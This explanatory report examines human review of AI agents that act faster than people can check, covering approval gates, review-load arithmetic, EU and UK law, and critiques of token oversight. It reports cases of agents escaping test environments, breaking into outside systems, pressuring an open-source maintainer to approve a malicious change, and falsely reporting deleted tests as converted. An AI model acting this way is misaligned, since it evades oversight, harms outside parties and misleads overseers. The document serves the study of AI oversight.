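# Human Review of AI Agents That Act Faster Than People Can Check

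## What human review of an AI agent is, and how speed strains it

Human review of an AI agent means a person checks what the agent is about to do, is doing or has done. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or changing files, over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and an agent with access to do these jobs can also delete the wrong file or publish private data. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes as the de facto response across agent frameworks. Software sorts the agent's proposed actions by risk and holds the risky ones until a person approves or refuses them. This depends on the reviewer keeping up, and agents now act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can check.

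*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. Software around the language model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. Because each step depends on the result of the last, nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might do. Testing before release therefore leaves gaps, and some checking has to happen while the agent works or afterwards.

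### Where a person can check

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace an outdated date-handling library in a company's billing software. Before changing anything, the agent can write a plan that lists which files it will change, in what order, and which tests it will run. The developer can read this in a minute or two, and misunderstandings are easiest to correct at this stage. But the agent is not bound by the plan. If the third file turns out to use the old library in an unexpected way, the agent makes a new plan that the developer has not approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers nonetheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

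The agent then searches the code, edits a file, installs the new library and runs the tests. The harness can pause before any of these actions and show the developer a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse that one action. The developer can then stop a harmful command before it runs, but recognizing one can be difficult. A command to delete a folder may be routine or disastrous, depending on what happened ten steps earlier. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces do little to help people keep track of those earlier steps. They also describe approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as they answer more requests.

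When the agent finishes, the developer can read the change as a whole, and many companies also require a sign-off, in which a second person approves the change before it goes live. The reviewer can now see how the pieces fit together but has more to read, and the amount grows as agents write more code each day. Reviewers may be tempted to rely on passing tests instead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants felt confident while missing silent defects, running generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed a fault.

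After the change is live, reviewers can still read the log, which records the agent's commands, their results and often the model's written reasoning. Reading it cannot undo a deletion, but it can show how the deletion happened and whether other agents are doing the same. However, Reid and colleagues note that the written reasoning does not always match what drove the agent's behaviour. When several agents divide a task, no single log contains the whole chain of decisions.

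The last point of review is the stop button. An agent may have started other agents, and if the developer halts the first one but the signal does not reach the rest, they keep running with nobody in charge of them. Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown that passes down to every sub-agent, with limits on how long each agent can run in case the shutdown fails. They would also give reviewers the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to its tools, and roll back actions that have not yet taken full effect.

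### In the loop and on the loop

These points of review fall into two arrangements. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it; permission prompts and sign-offs work this way, and so does a plan if the agent may not start without approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting while a person watches and can step in, using the log and the stop button. (Some writers use "in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and in the last of these the person may only be supplying feedback for further training.)

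An agent with a person in the loop waits for that person's decision, while an agent with a person on the loop keeps working and may have already acted by the time the person reacts. OpenAI disclosed that in September 2026 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person was investigating three minutes later, while the training run continued.

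Eighteen minutes is fast for a person, but whether it is fast enough depends on what the agent can reach in that time. OpenAI also replayed the records of an earlier incident, in which its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That would have left ample time to intervene, though a replay of a known incident is an easier test than a new one.

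### Four conditions for meaningful review

A person in either position can be present without checking anything. To review an action meaningfully, the reviewer needs time to examine it, independent information about it, the skill to judge it, and the power to refuse it. These four conditions are the standard for judging each form of review in the following sections.

Human review takes time, and an agent's speed directly reduces the time available. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) observes that such rules presuppose that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, no matter how much there is to review.

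Independent information means something other than the agent's own account of its work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent assigned to update a set of tests failed to convert one, deleted it, and then reported the tests as converted. A reviewer who read only that summary would have approved the work. Reviewers most need a second source, such as the list of deleted files, in sessions like these.

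A reviewer who seems qualified may lack the skill to check an agent's work. An experienced programmer may use an agent to write in a language they barely know, and Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too heavily on AI when working slightly outside their own field. Reviewers also need the power to refuse, so the system must halt an action when they reject it. The organisation must support them too. If each refusal delays a release and brings a complaint from a manager, reviewers have little power to refuse in practice.

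In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) arrived at a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. They treat timely intervention as dependent on the other three, which seems right, because a person with plenty of time but no information can only delay things.

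There is less evidence on how real reviewers perform than the volume of writing on the subject suggests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that researchers know little about how people oversee these systems at work, because most of the literature is either conceptual argument or controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

### The arithmetic of review load

The first condition, time, lends itself to calculation. Let N be the number of agents, a the actions that each takes in an hour, p the share of those actions that goes to a person, t the hours that a proper check takes, and R the number of reviewers. The review load is the reviewing time that the agents demand, divided by the time that the reviewers have:

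load = N · a · p · t / R

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, twenty agents each take 60 actions an hour, and the approval gate sends 10% of them to a person. That makes 120 reviews an hour, so a single reviewer working without breaks has 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours, the load on that reviewer is 6, and the company needs six reviewers to bring the load on each down to 1.

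Above a load of 1, either the queue grows or the checks get shorter. One reviewer who spends three minutes on every check completes 20 an hour. If the agents don't wait, for example because the reviewer is looking at finished work, 100 unchecked items pile up every hour, and by the end of an eight-hour day the backlog would take 40 hours to read. If the agents do wait, as they must with a human in the loop, the backlog is limited because a waiting agent makes no new requests, but the agents spend much of their time idle. Twenty approvals an hour release about 200 actions, where the agents could have taken 1,200, so the fleet runs at a sixth of its speed. Waits can also be long at a load slightly below 1, since requests arrive in bursts. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of randomly varying length, a load of 0.9 means an average wait of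 nine times the average length of a check, here 27 minutes.

Few companies buy agents to run them at a sixth of their speed, so reviewers are pressed to shorten t, the time they spend on each check. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a three-minute check clears the queue, and the arrangement looks healthy on a dashboard. *Flow-by-Flow* argues more generally that where review capacity grows slowly and anyone can expand output easily, review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two approval gates for the same coding agent, one sending a person five actions a day and the other five hundred. The second formally provides more oversight, but the paper argues that it leads to the worse outcome because each request uses up attention the reviewer will need for the dangerous one.

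Reid and colleagues call this failure oversight saturation. Agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and the activity compounds as the number of agents rises. In the progression they describe, reviewers come to over-trust the system and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. This is automation bias, the habit of following an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Repeated requests make reviewers scrutinize less, until they approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over the years they may lose the skill to judge the work. The problem thus begins with the first of the four conditions and spreads to the second and third. It can also last a long time before a failure reveals it, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and a reflexive "yes" is usually right.

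Their remedies correspond closely to the letters in the formula. An organisation can set a maximum load per reviewer and, when agents exceed it, slow them down (a smaller a), pause the less important ones (a smaller N) or add reviewers (a larger R). It can give reviewers better tools for searching logs, which lowers t without making the check worse. It can also lower p by letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions, but then no person looks at those actions, and the formula does not show that loss. An organisation only partly controls p, which also depends on the system being reviewed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%, about a third more.

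### How large the numbers are

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own use of agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same platform, each agent made roughly 45 decisions an hour, close to the 60 in the invented example. If people had spent three minutes reviewing each of 10% of those decisions, the work would have taken about five million hours, or a month for some 31,000 full-time reviewers, about one per agent.

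Anthropic uses software instead of people to screen every action before it runs, usually within seconds. The software blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include the number of harmful actions that got through. They do show that people could never have approved each action at this scale. Speed also strains the review of finished work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at the company.

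Individuals reach their limit much sooner. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, says people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and contrasts this with the roughly 10,000 that OpenAI set to work on a single mathematical problem. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, quotes Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, who has learnt to run no more than two or three at once because of the mental load. Neither limit comes from an experiment. With the invented numbers above, a lone reviewer reaches a load of 1 at just over three agents, which is close to Elliott's experience, though the match is partly luck.

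Many agents still run only briefly before a person intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, which typically worked for about 45 seconds without human intervention. That figure had stayed fairly stable, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The load can therefore be well below 1 for a developer with one agent and a short task, and the dispute over human review is mostly about people with more agents or longer tasks.

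### Four positions

Some would keep human approval and accept the delay, arguing that a person must answer for consequential actions. Amazon moved in this direction after outages in 2025 and 2026, whose causes remain in dispute. Critics reply that people approving actions at such speed are not actually reviewing them, and that their approval mainly supplies someone to blame. Others would replace the person with an automated reviewer, which is software, usually a second AI model, that approves or blocks the agent's actions. Still others would limit the agent's blast radius, meaning how much damage a single wrong action can do, so that people can check later and at their own pace. Nidhi Aggarwal, product chief at the security company HackerOne, recommends a similar approach in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026).

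## The case for requiring a person's approval

Few defenders of human approval want a person to approve everything. Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that his coding agents can produce dozens of changes in a day, and that a person reviewing that many will eventually rubber-stamp them. He has started building other agents to sort the changes. He still wants a person for some decisions, which he chooses by "what can be unwound versus what can't".

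The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a similar position. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. They recommend approval at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. In its strongest form, the view is that an agent should stop and wait for approval before certain actions, even if this causes a significant delay. Its defenders give four reasons.

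### Four reasons to make an agent wait

A person often knows things about the situation that nobody told the agent. An engineer may know that a customer is watching a demonstration this afternoon, so a routine restart of the server would be a bad idea. An agent that screens job applications and sends out rejections might mark down an applicant for a two-year gap in her work history, while the recruiter remembers from a phone call that she was caring for her father. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *What is ADM?* (2026) that a pattern true of most of a group may not hold for one of its members. The company can give the agent any facts that somebody thought to write down, but the engineer may only realise that the demonstration matters when she sees the request to restart.

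Garcia wants a person to approve acts that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or shipping goods. He also wants a person involved wherever an agent can place orders, and cites a Taco Bell drive-through where students found they could order 18,000 cups of water from the AI system. Singapore's government framework for agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, lists four triggers for human approval: irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions, behaviour unusual for the agent, and limits that the user has set.

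A rough calculation shows why reversibility matters so much. Let h be the chance that a requested action is harmful, c the reviewer's catch rate (the share of harmful actions that she stops) and D the cost if a harmful action goes through. Then

expected saving per request = h · c · D

Suppose an agent asks to delete a batch of old customer records. One such request in 1,000 is a mistake, a mistake costs £500,000, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. Asking her saves £400 per request on average, which easily pays for fifteen minutes of her time. If the company has a backup and can restore the records for £1,000, asking her saves 80 pence, and the agent might as well go ahead. (All these numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of harmless actions that she stops by mistake.)

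One argument for requiring approval is that a person must be responsible for what the agent did. Nobody can dismiss an agent, and it has no professional licence to lose. Garcia says he must personally sign off on audits as a security chief, and on business plans and spending in his other role. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) treats accountability as a purpose of oversight separate from reducing bias and error, because oversight assigns the job to a natural person. If something goes wrong, investigators then know whom to ask and can find out what that person knew when they approved the action.

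Finally, an organisation may owe a human decision to the people it affects. If software alone turns down a job applicant, she may object even if the software was right, because nobody considered her case or can explain the decision to her. This reason applies only when agents make decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to most of a coding agent's work.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

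People who want approval gates often cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but the article does not require them for most systems. It covers only high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The hiring agent would probably qualify, but a coding agent that repairs billing software normally would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them with suitable interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to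 suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of a possible tendency to automation bias, particularly when the system advises people who make the decisions;
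- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a list of suspects. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, is the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a wrong match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

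Only paragraph 5 explicitly requires an action to wait for a person. A provider could satisfy the rest with a human on the loop who watches the hiring agent, understands it and can stop it. The clause on automation bias also requires little, since a reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. Of the four conditions for meaningful review, the article addresses information, skill and the power to refuse, but never mentions the time a reviewer needs. A lawyer could argue that "effectively" in paragraph 1 implies enough time, but the text sets no maximum workload.

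No provider has to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force six days earlier. The law moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring agent, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, which AKOS wrote for Slovenian companies, gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. There are therefore no enforcement cases yet to show what regulators will accept as effective oversight.

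### When a person's involvement counts under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies, and regulators have had longer to consider what counts as human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this by paying somebody to approve whatever the software recommends.

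European data protection authorities anticipated the problem of token approval in their 2018 guidelines, which Spain's authority, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If somebody routinely applies the software's profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

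The AEPD turns this into questions that an organisation can ask about its reviewers. Can the reviewer change the outcome, and does she have the training to evaluate it? Is she penalised for disagreeing, or limited in how many decisions she may dispute? Does she have the information, tools and time she needs, and can she act before the decision takes effect? To show why time matters, the AEPD imagines a reviewer who must check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, and so would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

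British guidance is stricter about sampling. In its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO wants the relevant data weighed by a trained person with authority before the organisation applies each decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. If an approval gate sends a recruiter 10% of a hiring agent's rejections, the other 90% are solely automated. Involvement can also vary within a single process. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score and profile, while another candidate is rejected with a mouse click because of a low score.

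Solely automated decisions can be lawful. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) explains that UK law has moved from prohibiting them, with exceptions, to letting people challenge them. The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft circulating among the member states appeared to have dropped the change. Even under the current wording, agents make compliance harder to prove. In *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects reviewers to struggle to oversee an agent's entire decision process independently and to show that they intervened meaningfully.

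### How agent platforms hand decisions to people

Agent platforms have already built approval into their products, although these laws are not yet settled. According to Bengio and colleagues, Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" requires the user to supervise actively, and it declines some high-risk tasks altogether.

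Amazon Web Services distinguishes between confirmation and what it calls return of control. Suppose an AI customer service agent proposes a refund of £400. With confirmation, an employee can approve or refuse it. With return of control, the agent hands the pending refund to her, and she can change the amount to £40 or add information that the agent didn't have. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, similarly lets reviewers approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, under a policy that the developer can configure.

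In all three designs the agent pauses, shows a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit decision that the system records. The pause gives people a chance to stop irreversible acts, editing lets them supply missing context, and the record helps establish who is answerable. But the record is useful only if a person made the decision. Garcia points out that companies now give agents accounts that look much like employees' accounts, so a name beside an approval is weak evidence that a person gave it. He suggests that approvers may need to show they are present with a thumbprint, a camera or a physical security key.

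The companies also recognise the limits of approval prompts. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft, in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, argued for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. They also report that Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for frequent, minor errors, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 actions without harm are just about compatible with a true rate of one harmful action in 100.

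### A maintainer who refused

An incident in July 2026 shows that requiring a person's approval can stop an agent that is trying to get past it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in 10 of these runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a public open-source project and pressed one of the maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

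The change could not enter the project until a maintainer accepted it, so the agent's speed gave it no advantage. The maintainer could also inspect the proposed code directly. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, takes the incident as a reminder that approvers need this kind of independent context. The institute's own staff, by contrast, had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and a general security alert revealed them three days later. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour.

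AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it doesn't present the refusal as proof that human review is enough. It says some of the attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that could be trusted against a more capable agent. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. A single refusal shows that a person can stop a determined agent, but not how often people would.

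### Which arguments need a reviewer who catches errors

The argument from irreversibility depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If the reviewer of the deletion requests is tired and catches 5% of the mistakes instead of 80%, the average saving falls from £400 to £25 per request, which may not cover her time. The argument from context has the same weakness. The engineer's knowledge of the demonstration helps only if she notices that the command will restart the server. Both arguments for requiring approval are therefore weak unless the reviewer is competent and has enough time.

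The argument from a right to a human decision depends less on how many errors reviewers catch. The rejected applicant wants somebody to consider her case and give reasons, and a recruiter who reads the application carefully can do this even if he misses errors that better software would have avoided. The EU's data protection supervisor sets a higher bar in EDPS (2025), which defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A conscientious recruiter who improves nothing would fall short of it. The 2018 guidelines require authority, competence and attention to the data, without requiring proof of better results, which seems closer to what the applicant is owed. But a recruiter with a few seconds for each application cannot give her even this, so a high review load weakens the argument more than a low catch rate does.

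The law also doesn't always require approval in advance. Where it permits a solely automated decision, the safeguards that the ICO described in an older post include the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision. The company then needs a person to review only the decisions that people challenge. This is much less work, but it leaves applicants responsible for objecting, and some will never learn that they could have.

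A company can also keep someone at least partly answerable for an agent's actions without having a reviewer who catches errors. It can make a named manager responsible for the agent without asking her to approve each action. Approval adds evidence that a particular person agreed to a specific action, but this shows little more than who clicked if she had no realistic chance of seeing what was wrong with it.

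Critics reply that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not check. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a case in which advisors had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often left them unable to do so. If one of those classifications had harmed somebody, the advisor would have been on record as its reviewer. A person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled is sometimes called a moral crumple zone. Reviewers of high-risk AI face this risk because, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes, how closely they followed their oversight instructions will matter if the technology causes harm.

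Defenders of approval can best respond by assigning responsibility to whoever has control. An executive who signs an audit can usually demand more evidence, delay the signature or refuse it, so it is fair to hold her responsible for it. A reviewer with 30 seconds per request and a manager complaining about delays has none of these options. In that case, whoever decided how many agents to run and how many reviewers to hire should answer for the result.

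## The case that approval at speed is review in name only

Critics of approval doubt that giving reviewers more time would be enough, although defenders can answer many complaints by asking for it, since 30 seconds per request is plainly too little. The critics argue that people are poor at checking machines even when they aren't rushed, and that doing the work weakens the skills it requires. Some add that a weak check can be worse than none, because it lets an organisation use a system it should have fixed.

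### What automation leaves for people to do

The argument is four decades older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers of industrial plants who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced, and she takes over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. She also lacks a sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel for the process. A developer who switches to an agent's window to answer a permission prompt has not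 had that time to prepare. Bainbridge also reports a worry that the people watching automated plants at the time relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Watching is no easier, since the operator has to check the work of a system that the company installed because it does the job better than she does. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can verify it in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what she should judge by. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Forcing people to pay attention doesn't solve the problem either. Managers had operators write down instrument readings, but people can write down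 numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking to approve takes even less thought.

Bainbridge's point applies only partly to AI agents. A language model does not follow fully specified rules, so the reviewer has no rulebook to compare its actions with, which makes review harder. But checking an action can be much easier than doing it. An agent might take an hour to find and change every file that uses an old date-handling library, while a developer can see within seconds from the list of changes that it deleted a test. The point applies most strongly when judging an action takes the same work as choosing it, such as when an agent proposes one of several plausible fixes for a fault that nobody has diagnosed.

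### Why Green thinks oversight laws fail

Governments have since written human oversight into law. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American software for predicting reoffending or child neglect. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others require officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies requires.

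Read literally, a restriction on solely automated decisions lets organizations comply by adding a token reviewer, which European regulators' guidelines try to rule out. Policies that give officials discretion to override the software require more of them, but Green finds that officials often use that discretion badly. American judges who receive scores estimating a defendant's risk of being arrested again frequently override recommendations to release people, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Policies that demand meaningful human input usually rely on explanations of the software's reasoning, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

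Most of Green's objection doesn't depend on speed. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant doesn't face 120 requests an hour, so hiring more judges wouldn't answer it. That makes it a more serious challenge to human approval than the number of requests reviewers face. But his evidence comes mainly from predictions about people, which officials can't check when they decide, whereas someone reviewing a coding agent can often open the file. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The evidence therefore supports "usually unreliable" better than "impossible", and Green himself mostly describes what the vast majority of studies suggest.

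His second objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it has the influence that worried the court. He thinks officials who don't trust software to decide without frequent human correction should improve it or stop using it.

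The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose a company lets its agent delete customer records only because an employee approves each request. Her review reduces the risk if she catches most of the bad requests, but if she catches almost none, the company has taken on a risk it would otherwise have refused. So the second objection depends largely on the first. Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not justify some uses, such as police surveillance that would be unjust however accurate it became, but this has little bearing on software that repairs billing systems.

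### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who stops few errors can still be useful to an organisation as someone to hold responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system's reputation, and the operator takes the blame. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a summary of an earlier conference version, connects this to the phrase "human in the loop", which assures people that human judgement can always overrule the machine.

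Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the flight computer handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. At one point the wings' angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft they mainly monitored. American news reports still focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

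American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed. An approval gate invites similar reasoning. The software displayed the request and waited for an answer, as designed, so an investigator who looks no further will blame only the employee who clicked "yes".

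Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the machine instead of the technicians who operated it. Elish points out that months of inquiry had already identified the manufacturer's fault by the time the accidents became public, and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong. This suggests that an operator is most likely to be blamed when a failure is public immediately and she appears to have had a chance to stop it. A log showing that she approved the action creates that appearance, whether or not the prompt gave her useful information. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so her cases don't show how courts would treat such a log.

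### How overseeing agents could make people worse at it

The 2026 critics apply these ideas to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start with a user who must both finish her own task with the agent's help and guard against the agent's mistakes. For each approval, she has to judge the proposed step, foresee its side effects and remember the plan it belongs to.

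Approval fatigue then sets in, and people do not easily switch mid-task from quick, automatic judgement to slow deliberation when a dangerous request arrives. The agent also does the searching and diagnosing that used to keep the reviewer's skills fresh, so she gradually loses the ability to judge the work. A newcomer who has always used agents may never develop it. Eventually the reviewer no longer knows enough about the state of the project to step in when she needs to.

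Finally, reviewers' approvals can affect how agents are trained. Developers commonly train and evaluate models on signals from users, such as which outputs they accept. If tired reviewers accept confident summaries and simplified plans, and a developer treats those approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour agents that produce more of both. Such plans are easier to approve and harder to check, so the next reviewer does worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, provided approval becomes a poor measure of whether the action was right.

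The evidence for these steps is uneven. Decades of research on other kinds of automation and some recent observations of developers using coding agents support the early ones. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own accounts and on an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from approving database commands. They describe the training loop as a possibility and do not show it happening in a deployed agent. The slogan also conflates delegating work with reviewing it. Most of the skill loss comes from letting the agent do the work, whoever reviews it afterwards, so a developer who still writes code by hand for part of the week should lose less than one who only approves.

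One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

Passi and Singh trace the difficulty to the instructions. A scientist who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to choose how to reach that goal, and its choices can drift away from what she meant. In the computational biology laboratory where they did their fieldwork, to invent an example, the drift could start with a step as small as discarding incomplete records to make an analysis run. The agent's later steps then build on the altered data, and each may look reasonable on its own. Passi and Singh conclude that builders and deployers must share the burden of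 oversight instead of leaving it to the user. Samir Passi co-wrote both of these works, and Mitchell and colleagues build openly on Bainbridge and Green, so the critics did not reach their agreement independently.

### A practitioner's version

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, made a similar case to The Register in June 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his view that human approval is not the gold standard that companies take it for. He describes a "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually accept worse practice because nothing bad follows. His example is an emergency unit where alarms sound constantly, and staff react to every one on the first day but stop after enough false alarms. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains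 pour surveiller certaines IA*, he expects the same of an analyst who approves an agent's actions several times a minute, except that the decline can go unnoticed for much longer.

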